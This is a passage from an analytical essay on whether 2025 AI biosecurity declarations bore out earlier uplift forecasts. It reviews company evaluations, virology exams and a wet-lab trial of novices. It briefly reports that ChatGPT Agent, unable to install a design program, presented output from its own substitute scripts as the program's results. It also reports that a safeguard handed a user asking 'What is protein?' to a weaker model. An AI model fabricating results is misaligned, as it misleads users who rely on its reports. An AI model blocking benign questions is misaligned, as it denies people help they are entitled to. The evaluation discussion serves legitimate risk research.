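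The plainer claims come from newsletters and forums. After the release of Claude Opus 4, Coffey wrote in *Anthropic's new AI makes it easier for terrorists to create bioweapons* that a "hair-raising prediction" had "quickly become a reality". Her source was Kaplan's interview with TIME, in which he expressly declined to make that claim. The forum post *Smokey, This Is Not Nam, or Already Over the Red Line* asserts that "novice uplift" for chemical weapons is "long past", and that the wider point should not need proving to anyone paying attention.

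The 2026 essay *How to solve AI biosecurity* makes a more careful case. It quotes a December 2024 review that saw no immediate risk, and treats OpenAI's statement in April 2025 that its models were approaching its High threshold, and Anthropic's ASL-3 decision in May, as a reversal. But the review covered the models of 2024, and OpenAI had not said that its models had crossed the threshold. The essay also credits the 2.53-fold result with triggering ASL-3, although Anthropic had decided in advance to apply those protections to its next top model.

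People who have worked on the problem for years tend to put the danger later. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that AI now posed real risks to cybersecurity and that biological risks "may soon follow". SecureBio helped with all three assessments, so it has more reason than most to say that the moment has come. Yet its *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment*, also from 2026, describes a model "crossing into dangerous biological capability" as something still to prepare for. (The name refers to Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking skill had alarmed governments and banks.) *AI and Biological Risk*, which took the 2025 declarations into account, gave late 2025 as its median date for AI that could support novices in acquiring and using biological weapons. Its author thought that existing models could support only experts.

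### The case that the warnings came true

The case for vindication starts with the dates of the declarations. Anthropic declared two months before Amodei's forecast window opened, OpenAI eight days before, and Google DeepMind a week after. That is impressively close for a forecast made two years earlier.

The timing of the declarations is stronger evidence against some sceptics of Amodei's forecast than against others. One sceptic in 2023 might have thought that a model would never offer more than a search engine. Another might have expected models to do brilliantly in biology exams within a few years but to give a novice little help at the laboratory bench. Suppose, with invented figures again, that a declaration by August 2025 was 90% likely if Amodei was right, 70% likely if the exam sceptic was right and 20% likely if the search-engine sceptic was right. The declarations would then favour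 Amodei over the search-engine sceptic by 4.5 to 1, but over the exam sceptic by only about 1.3 to 1.

The exam sceptic's figure is so high because of how companies used to clear their models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, explained in February 2026 that companies could use models' below-expert scores on biology question sets to help rule out the danger. They lost that evidence once models outscored the experts. Epoch AI found that models were below the human experts on most of these question sets in early 2023 and had clearly passed them by mid-2025. It argued that a poor score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is "highly ambiguous". A company that declares whenever it cannot rule out danger will therefore start declaring at about the time models outscore the experts, whether or not the models can help anyone make a weapon.

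Each company also left a weaker model undeclared (Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), so none was declaring every model out of nervousness or for show.

According to Amodei, Anthropic also later released Sonnet 4.5 under ASL-3, so a model from the middle of its range got the protections once that range had become more capable. This counts against the objection that Anthropic was merely protecting its flagship product. The pattern shows that the companies could tell a stronger model from a weaker one, but not that the threshold lay between the two.

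Declaring also cost the companies money, and people tend to believe a statement more when making it is expensive for the speaker. Amodei wrote that the classifiers account for close to 5% of the total cost of running some of Anthropic's models. Claude was bringing in more than $2 billion a year at the time of the first declaration, and Kaplan told Perrigo that month, "We really don't want to impact customers". Safeguards can also irritate users. In June 2026, Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" had made Claude Fable 5 hand the user over to a weaker model.

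A reluctant company's declaration carries more weight. Suppose such a company declared only 2% of models clearly below the threshold, 40% of those near it and 80% of those over it. A declaration would then raise the probability that a model is over the threshold to 55% instead of 45%. According to Epoch AI, AI companies arguably have an incentive to test too little or under-report what they find, because a worrying result brings extra work and delay.

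But the expense mostly shows that the companies were sincere. The classifiers cost the same whether the model is over the threshold or just under it, so paying for them shows that Anthropic took the risk seriously, but not whether it was right to. The company also tried to keep the cost down. Kaplan said it was trying to block only "the most pernicious" biological misuse, by which he meant the kind that could cause a pandemic.

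### The sceptics' case

The sceptics' most obvious point is that the companies acted because they were unsure. Five months before the first declaration, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the published research and concluded that current models "do not pose an immediate risk". None of the studies it found that compared a model with the internet alone had established a statistically significant gain. On this view, the companies had no new finding when they made the declarations and had only changed how they responded to the lack of one. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (February 2026) said that the companies had "rapidly changed their tune" and now led with uncertainty.

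The declarations do not refute Peppin and colleagues, who were writing about earlier models and did not rule out that future ones would be more dangerous. But new doubt can be informative. Anthropic had cleared Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 but could not clear Opus 4 in May. In the invented example, that change lowers "clearly below" from 50% to 6%. Anyone who relied on the 2024 review to say that the next generation would also be harmless was claiming more than Peppin and colleagues had.

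Three of the four studies in the review's table used the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, so a flaw in Gryphon's test design could have affected most of the evidence that models gave no help.

A more basic disagreement is whether a lack of knowledge is what holds attackers back. Barak argued that it largely is, because materials are less of a barrier for biological threats than for nuclear ones. Security therefore depends more on the "scarcity of knowledge and lab skills", he said, and an unprotected ChatGPT Agent could narrow the gap in knowledge, as Nolan reported. Steph Batalis, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Transformer that it is "really hard to say" whether knowledge or something else is the barrier, because there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history. Most of the biosecurity experts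 Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices.

If Batalis's doubts are justified, a model could match a virologist's knowledge and still not help a novice cause mass casualties. Companies that test for knowledge would then have to keep declaring models that never cross the threshold. This is the most serious objection to treating the declarations as confirmation of the forecasts, and the declarations contain nothing to rebut it.

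Sceptics can also point out that Amodei made the forecast and, two years later, helped decide that Anthropic could not clear Opus 4 of the risk. Nobody outside the company had to agree, and as Perrigo noted, it faces no external penalty for breaking its own policy.

This matters even if Amodei acted in good faith. The worry that made him warn the Senate would also make him quicker to see danger in an ambiguous test, so the forecast and the declaration may share a cause. Anthropic also had a reason to act early that was unrelated to how dangerous Opus 4 was. Amodei (2023) told the senators that the company wanted to contribute to a "race to the top" on safety and hoped to inspire others in the industry to raise their standards. A company with that aim would want to be the first to adopt stronger safeguards. In the example, both Amodei's worry and the company's aim push Anthropic's declaration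 towards the 26% end of the range.

OpenAI and Google had no such attachment to Amodei's forecast, and their declarations are the best answer to this objection. Both companies compete with Anthropic, and neither gains by making Amodei look prescient. OpenAI had also said in April 2025, a month before Anthropic's announcement, that its models were approaching its threshold, so it was not simply copying. But if Anthropic's "race to the top" worked, some of the pressure on its rivals to declare came from Anthropic, and the more successful that strategy was, the less independent their declarations are. The three declarations together should therefore count as stronger evidence than one, but weaker evidence than three independent declarations.

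Some people suspect that the declarations were advertising. When a company says its model might help build a biological weapon and describes its elaborate safeguards, the model seems very clever and the company seems both powerful and responsible, even if the wording is hedged. Public belief in the danger may also help Anthropic politically. Amodei used his June 2026 essay to call for mandatory outside testing of advanced models for biological risk, and he has complained that rivals can undercut careful companies by leaving out classifiers.

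If declaring a possible biological risk were good publicity, more companies would probably have done it. Epoch AI looked at eight AI developers in June 2025 and found that four of them (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had, as far as it knew, published nothing about whether they tested for biological risk. A declaration could also put off customers by suggesting that the product might help terrorists, and give regulators a reason to consider regulating it.

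The publicity motive would have to be strong to change these estimates much. Suppose it led a company following "declare unless ruled out" to declare 20% of the models that are clearly below the threshold, instead of 5%. A declaration would then raise the probability that a model is over the threshold to 38% instead of 45%. The probability that it is clearly below would differ more, falling only to 20% instead of 6%. So someone who suspects that a declaration was marketing has good reason to doubt that the model was anywhere near the threshold, but less reason to change their estimate of whether it was over.

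### Why caution can be right when the danger is improbable

A company has to decide what to do before it can find out whether the danger is real, and leaving out safeguards that were needed has a far higher expected cost than adding ones that weren't. A rough calculation, again with invented figures, illustrates the difference. Suppose safeguards cost $100 million a year in computing, staff and lost customers. Suppose also that a model over the threshold without safeguards has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of being used in an attack that kills a million people, and that safeguards would halve that chance. If each life is valued at $10 million, such an attack would cost $10 trillion.

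If the model is certainly over the threshold, the safeguards would then prevent an expected $5 billion of harm a year. If there is only a 20% chance that it is over, they would prevent an expected $1 billion, which is ten times what they cost. The company breaks even at a probability of 2%, so it should install the safeguards even if it thinks they are probably unnecessary.

This argument works for almost any disaster if the disaster is assumed to be big enough, which is a good reason to be suspicious of it. It depends heavily on the chance that somebody would attempt and carry out an attack, and nobody knows that chance. If it is 1 in 100,000 a year instead of 1 in 1,000, the safeguards prevent only $50 million of expected harm even when the model is certainly over the threshold, and they are no longer worth the money. The money may also be better spent on other measures. David Manheim,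 founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that the "vast majority" of what people should do to reduce biological risk "have nothing to do with AI". Batalis agreed, and Transformer's first suggestion was to screen orders for synthetic DNA, which American law did not require.

METR gave a more practical reason for moving early. Good classifiers probably take teams of engineers months to build, and a developer that waits for a trial to show the danger will have to improvise them after the dangerous model is finished. Early use also lets developers find out which legitimate questions the classifiers block by mistake. METR distinguished when a company should start developing safeguards from when they must work reliably, and Anthropic's advance decision looks like a sensible answer to the first question. On that reading, the decision shows that the company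 expected to need the safeguards before long, but it is only weak evidence of whether Opus 4 needed them.

Justifying a precaution therefore requires much less evidence than confirming a forecast. In June 2025, Epoch AI judged that Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3, but also that the existing tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. These judgments are consistent. With the invented figures, a company acts correctly whenever it puts the danger above 2%, so knowing only that it acted correctly tells us only that its estimate was above 2%. Saying that Amodei's forecast came true requires a probability much nearer to 100%.

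If later work showed that Opus 4 had been below the threshold, Anthropic's decision to protect it would still have been reasonable given what the company knew in May 2025, just as a hospital can be right to isolate a patient whose fever turns out to be harmless. Amodei's forecast would still have to be judged by what models could actually do, because that is what he was predicting.

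## The companies' own tests behind the declarations

When Anthropic and OpenAI made their declarations, their evidence consisted of written plans, the opinions of experts who had questioned the models, and scores on exams and computer exercises. Neither company had tested its new model with novices doing laboratory work. Anthropic's planning trial came closest to measuring uplift. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a July comparison of seven large developers by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, lists such a trial only for Anthropic.

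### Anthropic's planning trial

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, groups of 8–10 people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet. The others could also consult a Claude model without its safeguards and use its research tools. Anthropic hired the participants, whom it called novices, through two suppliers of contract workers. Staff at the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric covering the main steps.

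The internet-only group scored 25% ± 13% on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42% ± 11% and the Opus 4 group 63% ± 13%. Anthropic calculated an uplift of 1.70x for Sonnet 4 and 2.53x for Opus 4. Every participant still had critical failures, which are mistakes serious enough to make a plan fail.

Anthropic compared these ratios with two levels it had published in February with its results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and an uplift of 5 or more would add significant risk. Anthropic based both levels on its own analysis of how much uplift would be dangerous in a "real-world" trial. It then applied them to written plans, which it regarded as a much weaker stand-in for reality. It called this conservative, presumably because people find it easier to improve a plan than to carry one out. Epoch AI complained that readers could not tell where the numbers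 came from.

An uplift of 2.8 on a starting score of 25% would mean an average of 70%. The Opus 4 group averaged 63% ± 13%, a range that includes 70%, so the trial could not show whether Opus 4 had passed the level. Anthropic concluded that the result was too close to rule out ASL-3. The Sonnet 4 range ends at 53%, which supports the decision to clear that model, but the Sonnet 4 group used an early version that was probably less capable than the one Anthropic released.

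Anthropic did not define "±" in its account of the trial, but the conclusion about Opus 4 holds under every usual reading. If it marks a 95% confidence interval, the range is the one above. If it marks the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual scores, the 95% interval for the average of a group of nine is about 53% to 73%. If it marks the standard error, the interval is much wider.

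The control group's score is just as uncertain, and it affects the ratio more because it is the denominator. Opus 4's uplift would be about 1.7 if the true internet-only average were 38%, and more than 5 if it were 12%. Treating both "±" figures as 95% intervals and combining them gives a plausible range of very roughly 1.4 to 4.4. The second decimal place in "2.53" is hard to justify with groups this small.

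The marking scheme also affected the results. In February, Anthropic reported an uplift of about 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the figure fell to 1.53 after Deloitte updated its rubric. That drop is twice as large as the gap between Opus 4's result and 2.8. With both models now scored on the new rubric, the step from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4 looks bigger.

Epoch AI noticed that no group could have reached the upper level if the rubric stops at 100%, because five times the unassisted group's 25% is 125%. Anthropic also expressed this level as a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but that does not solve the problem. Epoch AI guessed that raw uplift is the share of the assisted group's score that the model accounts for, in which case 0.8 is equivalent to a fivefold ratio. If it is the difference between the two scores, the assisted group would have needed 105%. By this measure, the trial could have reassured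 Anthropic or left it in doubt, but it could not have shown that the model had reached the upper level.

In February, Anthropic had used a more attainable measure. It specified in advance that an average score of 80% in the assisted group would indicate ASL-3 capabilities, and that a score below 50% would suggest that several key steps were wrong. Opus 4's 63% also falls between these thresholds.

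### What a ratio of plan scores leaves out

A plan's score does not measure its chance of working. In the Claude 3.7 Sonnet trial, one Anthropic employee using the model scored 91%, but that plan, like all the others, contained critical failures. If every plan in the Opus 4 trial would also have failed, the chance of success was zero with or without the model, regardless of its effect on the scores.

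The ratio could equally understate the danger. Suppose a project has five independent steps, and the trial scores are the chances of getting each step right. The chance of getting all five right would rise from about 0.1% with only the internet to about 10% with Opus 4, a hundredfold uplift. People outside the company can't tell whether the ratio overstates or understates the danger, because they haven't seen how the rubric weighs a fatal mistake against several harmless ones.

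Participants in the written trial could not try anything out. A real attacker would have to obtain materials and do the work by hand, and many people with good plans would fail at this. But a real attacker could also spend months on it, discover a mistake and go back to the model for help. Anthropic lists tacit knowledge, access to materials and persistence as things a written trial misses. Leaving out the first two probably makes the trial overstate the risk, while leaving out persistence could make it understate the risk.

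### Experts and long virology tasks

Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience also spent three days questioning the models, with and without safeguards, to judge whether releasing one without ASL-3 protection would meaningfully increase the risk. They reported that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of the route to a weapon. It still did poorly in other important parts, and its errors would have prevented success "for many actors", which leaves open whether some would have succeeded. They rated Sonnet 4 about level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and clearly below Opus 4.

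Sessions like these can reveal abilities that exam writers did not think to test. They are a poor guide to how much the same model would help a novice, because an expert knows what to ask and can tell a good answer from a plausible wrong one. They also have no control group, so they cannot measure uplift.

The model worked alone with software tools on two long virology tasks. Each task involved a different pathogen and combined design work on a computer with writing laboratory protocols. Anthropic treated a score below 50% as good evidence that a model lacked the ability and a score above 80% as evidence that it had it. Scores in between called for more testing.

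Opus 4 scored 83% on the first task and 72% on the second, passing the level meant to count as positive evidence on one of the two. Anthropic wrote only that the results increased its concern. There are decent reasons for that restraint, since the 83% is the best of five attempts and the improvement over earlier models came mostly from designing genetic sequences rather than from the laboratory protocols, where a novice would presumably need the most help.

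There is disagreement about how much to credit a model for its best attempt. On a separate set of biology questions, Opus 4 averaged 45%, but taking the best of 30 attempts at each question raised that to 81%. Anthropic preferred the average, arguing that an attacker could not tell which of the 30 answers was right. Stein-Perlman's *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (2025), a critique from June, argues the opposite for tests of AI research ability, where a user can often try several times and pick the best result. Anthropic's argument probably fits biology better, at least for novices, who would discover that an answer was wrong only by failing in the laboratory.

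Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%, in the middle zone on both tasks. Anthropic cleared it partly because it scored below 80%, although the company's policy calls for strong evidence that a model lacks the ability, and by Anthropic's own definition only a score under 50% provides that. Stein-Perlman fairly objected, more generally, that Anthropic kept pointing out that Sonnet 4 was weaker than Opus 4, which does not show that Sonnet 4 was safe. The planning trial supports clearing Sonnet 4 better than the virology tasks do.

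Anthropic's tests were also not fully independent of one another, because Deloitte worked on four of the six that Anthropic listed for ASL-3. Deloitte graded the plans, did the questioning, helped to build the virology tasks and wrote a set of 33 questions about biological weapons. If its staff had a mistaken idea of where attackers get stuck, the mistake would affect all four tests.

### The Virology Capabilities Test and other exams

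Exams are the cheapest tests to run and the easiest to compare between companies. The most demanding public one in 2025 was the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), 322 questions that SecureBio wrote to measure the practical knowledge needed to troubleshoot experiments. Many questions include an image. In the hardest version, which Anthropic used, each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it selects all the true ones and none of the false ones.

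Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-fields, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, as Epoch AI reported. OpenAI still kept o3 below its High threshold. Either OpenAI did not think that beating specialists at troubleshooting questions amounts to helping a novice cause severe harm, or it gave more weight to something else. Stein-Perlman pointed out that OpenAI never explained which. o3 matched or clearly beat the experts on three of the four biological tests OpenAI published for it, and OpenAI did not say what result would have put the model over the threshold.

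The VCT did not separate Anthropic's models any better. All of them beat the expert average, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had cleared in February. Opus 4 scored only slightly higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic therefore called the test saturated. Epoch AI thought this was probably a mistake, since the best score on record was under 50%. Both are right in a sense, because scores could still rise, but the test could no longer help to rule out danger, which was Anthropic's reason for using it.

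Epoch AI considered the VCT much more informative than the other public exams because it tests tacit knowledge. But it can only test tacit knowledge that can be put into words, which is the kind Sandbrink expected AI assistants to supply. A high VCT score is therefore decent evidence that a model can advise like an experienced colleague, but no evidence about whether a novice can describe the problem properly, follow the advice and do the work with enough manual skill.

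The results on Deloitte's 33 questions about biological weapons point the other way. Opus 4 gave better answers than the experts on 17, one fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's threshold was 27. Stein-Perlman called this threshold and the one for the planning trial "absurd". The complaint makes sense for the questions, because a model exactly as good as the experts would beat them about half the time, so 17 out of 33 looks like parity with people who hold doctorates in the field. Anthropic also warned that the human grading made the scores unreliable, and it had originally reported 17 rather than 18 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

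Anthropic also used LAB-Bench, a public test of general laboratory skills. Opus 4 reached or passed the human level in the parts on protocols, DNA sequences and cloning, but fell well short in the fourth, on reading scientific figures. It therefore missed the threshold, which required the human level in all four parts.

### What OpenAI measured in ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI ran its biological tests mainly on a version of ChatGPT Agent that it had trained not to refuse. Unlike Anthropic, it did not assign a level of concern to each test.

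| Test | Task | ChatGPT Agent's result | Experts' result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Give written answers on five stages of creating a biological threat | Above 20% at every stage, as was o3 | Not reported |
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 questions | Diagnose laboratory problems from text and images | Above the experts, but no higher than earlier models | Average of 40% |
| Protocol questions, 108 questions | Find and fix a serious error planted in a published protocol | Best of the models, but below the experts | Median of 42%; 54% for experts' consensus answers |
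| Tacit knowledge questions | Answer questions that normally require contacts in the field or hands-on experience | Between the two expert figures, like the other models | 63% for a PhD scientist at the 80th percentile; 80% for consensus answers |
| World-Class Biology, 10 selected questions | Answer questions that depend on searching the literature thoroughly | 4 correct, against an average of 1.5 for o3 | Not reported for this selection |
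| Expert sessions, 7 experts | Help with dangerous biological tasks for 3–5 hours | Average success of about 7.7 on a 10-point scale | Not applicable |

ChatGPT Agent and o3 differ very little in the first four rows. The virology questions had stopped being informative long before, since even the much older GPT-4o outscored the experts. The protocol questions were still hard, and they show how web access can distort a score. In April, OpenAI had reported 43% for o3 with browsing, just above the median expert. By July it had taken further steps to stop models looking up the answers, and o3's score fell below the median expert's.

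It is also unclear how much the protocol questions reveal about real danger. The model has to fix errors that the examiners deliberately introduced into a published protocol, but Epoch AI pointed out that somebody following a protocol could look up the correct version.

The evidence that ChatGPT Agent was a step forward came mostly from people who used it. SecureBio's eight testers saw a gain over o3 on search-heavy tasks. SecureBio's clearest numerical result was a score of 4 out of 10 on the World-Class Biology questions. A model no better than o3 would get four or more right about one time in twenty. However, SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually failed and that rewarded literature searches, which is where improvement was most likely. On 15 hard VCT questions, ChatGPT Agent failed just as o3 had.

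SecureBio also ran computer-based exercises, in which the model was nearly perfect at designing DNA fragments for a common laboratory technique and partly successful at a task that simulated obtaining a pathogen. When it could not install a biological design program, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's results. An expert might have caught this, but a novice would probably have carried on with fabricated data.

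The model scored lower than o3 in two further SecureBio tests, but the product had apparently changed during testing and begun to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning, without its usual long searches. This episode illustrates OpenAI's caution that its results are a lower bound on what a model can do, since better prompting or more training could bring out more.

The seven experts OpenAI invited gave the most useful evidence about who benefits. They thought the model's answers approached the level of a specialist and that it could compress days of research into minutes. They expected graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields to gain most, because these people already had laboratory experience and judgement. Inexperienced users would still need practical skills. The model also gave wrong details that could set even a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands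 of dollars. The experts saw a resourceful, persistent novice as the real threat. Their evidence supports expecting uplift among the partly trained more than among the novices in the 2023 warnings, though seven people's impressions over a few hours are not conclusive.

### OpenAI's quizzes for novices

OpenAI did compare novices with and without ChatGPT Agent, but on a different question. After a trial run with experienced testers who had no biosafety training, a contractor recruited people with backgrounds in science or engineering other than biology. Participants had at least a day to get used to the product. Each then took two 60-minute quizzes, each with 10–15 long-answer questions, on producing either abrin, a plant toxin, or anthrax. They could use search engines for one quiz and ChatGPT Agent for the other.

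| Quiz | Without ChatGPT Agent | With ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3% (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9% (48 people) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4% (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7% (33 people) |

Here OpenAI did define the "±" figures as 95% confidence intervals. The uplift was about 1.13 for abrin and 0.98 for anthrax, so people did slightly worse with the model on the anthrax quiz.

OpenAI had designed the study to detect a large effect, which it defined as a gap of 0.6 standard deviations between the two averages. It tested whether the gain was larger than that and got p-values of 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax, when a value below 0.05 would normally count as support. These p-values are close enough to 1 to be fairly good evidence against a large gain, rather than just a sign that the study was too small. The reverse test, of whether the gain was smaller than the benchmark, would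 give about 0.05 and 0.01. A modest gain remains possible. On the abrin quiz, the published intervals are compatible with anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 15.

Participants used a pre-release version of the ordinary product, and OpenAI reported the quizzes among its tests of safeguards. The results suggest that the product, including its refusals and filters, did not help people much in an hour. They don't show how much the model could help a novice without those safeguards, or whether the underlying model had reached High, because nobody in the study used that version.

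The gap between OpenAI's 1.13 and Anthropic's 2.53 therefore does not show that Claude was more dangerous than ChatGPT. Anthropic removed the safeguards, gave people up to two days and asked for a whole plan, while OpenAI left the safeguards on, allowed an hour and asked separate questions. Any of these differences could account for the gap.

### The companies' defence of proxies

Both companies admit that their tests measure real-world uplift only indirectly. Anthropic wrote in the Claude 4 system card that it was unsure how uplift on a test translates to the real world, and that its best estimates depended on a probabilistic model. It also divided its tests into "rule-out" and "rule-in" tests. A dangerous model should pass a rule-out test, so a model that fails one is probably safe. A rule-in test is meant to show that a model is dangerous, and it is much harder to run because it usually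 needs human participants. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests, and by May 2025 it had few left that Opus 4 clearly failed.

Anthropic defended its approach at greater length in September in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). It agreed that a quiz alone is not enough and pointed to the planning trial. Participants with the Claude 4 models also had substantially fewer critical failures than the internet-only group, although none avoided them entirely. Anthropic concluded that AI could plausibly give a malicious non-expert better help than the internet could, a modest claim that the trial supports.

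In the same post, Anthropic disclosed a small wet-lab trial from 2024 in which eight people followed basic biology protocols, some with a version of Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift. But everyone did surprisingly well, including those without Claude, and the company took this as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many people think.

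If novices can manage laboratory work with only a search engine, then more people are capable of it than the sceptics assume, but a model has less to add. A test with eight people also can't show much. Even if they were split evenly, and all four with Claude succeeded while only one of the four without it did, the difference would not be statistically significant by the usual standard. Basic protocols are also much easier than the hardest steps in making a weapon, where Amodei saw the danger in 2023.

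Epoch AI doubted that even good laboratory trials would settle the argument. A trial may overstate uplift if the task is too easy or the organisers provide equipment that an attacker would have to find, and it may understate uplift if it ends after a few weeks or the participants are less motivated than an attacker. Still, Epoch AI considered such trials the most likely way to answer people who think hands-on skill is the real barrier. By September 2025, Anthropic was co-sponsoring a larger trial through the Frontier Model Forum, with the pandemic-prevention non-profit Sentinel Bio, to find out whether AI could enable non-experts to do expert-level laboratory work.

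## Controlled trials by outside researchers

Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran the larger trial that Anthropic was co-sponsoring in September 2025. The laboratory work took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025, and Active Site published the results in February 2026. Earlier evidence came mostly from planning studies. OpenAI and the research organisation RAND each published one in 2024, and neither found a statistically significant gain from the models of the time.

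### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 153 adults with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main laboratory techniques. About four in five were undergraduates. Half came from the biological sciences and another third from other science and engineering subjects, so most fit the "basic technical backgrounds" in Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold.

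The team randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The second group began with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and others, and got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when those came out in August. None of the models had safety classifiers on. Before the assignment, everyone took a four-hour course in using language models. The internet group could read online forums but not post on them, and the network blocked AI tools. Four people in that group later admitted to using AI occasionally, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

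Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had five tasks: measuring tiny volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring a quantity of RNA. The middle three were the "core" tasks, which together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how, and the list of available materials included irrelevant ones. Participants could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them, and the team registered its main outcome before the trial began.

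That outcome was success at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models achieved it, as did five of the 76 without them. Active Site's plain-language summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, breaks the results down by task.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.759 |
| Liquid handling | 78% | 82% | 0.329 |
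| Cell culture (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 0.059 |
| DNA assembly (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.752 |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% | 0.192 |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 0.290 |

The P-value in the first row means that if the models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur about 76% of the time. The models clearly did not have a huge effect on finishing, but it is much less clear whether they had a moderate one, because so few people finished. Two more finishers in the model group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

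Still, the count of finishers is some evidence about whether the models helped. If each hypothesis is given the starting success rate that suits it best, a split of five finishers and four is about seven times as probable if the models made no difference as if they tripled the success rate. It is only about 2.6 times as probable as if they doubled it. In the invented example used earlier to weigh declarations, an observer concluded from a company's announcement that there was a 45% chance the model was over the threshold. If "over the threshold" means tripling novices' success at work like this, the core result lowers that chance to about 10%. If a doubling is enough, the chance falls only to about 24%.

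The other results are more favorable to the models. In cell culture, the task where they seemed to help most, the gap of 13.5 percentage points in success rates fell just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant (P = 0.025). That second result is weaker evidence than its P-value suggests, because the team tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests, and excluding people who left early can unbalance groups that started out alike. People with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Having a model was associated with about 1.8 times the odds of success on this task, roughly the same as scoring one standard deviation higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning (about 1.9 times).

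After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the data from all five tasks. They estimated that AI help multiplies the success rate at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% chance of some gain. For finishing the three core tasks, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). If about 66 in every 1,000 such people can finish with only the internet, about 21 more would finish with AI help at the estimated factor of 1.32, and about 89 more at the top of the range.

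Amodei described a doubling or tripling. The trial is compatible with a doubling at the bench, but a tripling lies just outside its interval. The top of the interval, 2.62, is also below the 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable, so Opus 4 and its contemporaries would have passed narrowly.

Small gains on separate tasks multiply, though, as they do across the steps of a written plan. Three independent tasks with an uplift of 1.42 each would give an overall uplift of about 2.9, and five would give about 5.8. The core result shows no sign of this multiplication, but it depends on nine people.

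Participants with models also got further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that more people in the model group had completed each step except the last step of DNA assembly. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability of a real benefit, depending on the task. A lead on 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it seems, because the steps come in order and a person who starts a task and stays with it is counted several times. But partial progress still matters, because a novice who gets further in eight weeks may well finish in sixteen.

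### How directly the trial tests the 2023 forecast

This trial comes closer than any other published evidence to testing what Amodei told the Senate. It overlapped with the start of his forecast window in late July 2025 and included Claude Opus 4, the subject of Anthropic's precautionary declaration a month before the trial began. The classifiers were off, which approximated his condition that guardrails were missing. Participants did the physical work themselves, so the trial tested the broad reading of "all the missing pieces".

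The match with Anthropic's declaration is looser than it seems because participants chose which models to use. All Claude models together produced about a quarter of the text participants received, Gemini models about a third, and OpenAI's models the rest. The result therefore reflects the leading models of mid-2025 in general, including several, such as o3, that their developers had not declared.

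The trial also left out much of what an attacker would have to do. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to buy anything. They practised the tasks separately instead of carrying out one project from start to finish, and the DNA assembly was simpler than in real projects. The virus was harmless, unable to replicate by itself, and generally considered easier to make than influenza. These conditions make success more likely than it would be for a real novice, but they do not necessarily exaggerate the uplift. A model might be especially good at helping somebody plan a laboratory or fit the stages of a project together, which the trial did not test.

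Other features of the trial probably hid some of the models' value. Participants had only four hours of training, and 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failing experiment is one of the more useful things to show a model. Participants could not study between sessions, they earned an hourly wage rather than pursuing a goal of their own, and the trial stopped after eight weeks. But heavier users of the models were not clearly more successful at cell culture, so it is far from certain that more practice would have changed the result. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate.

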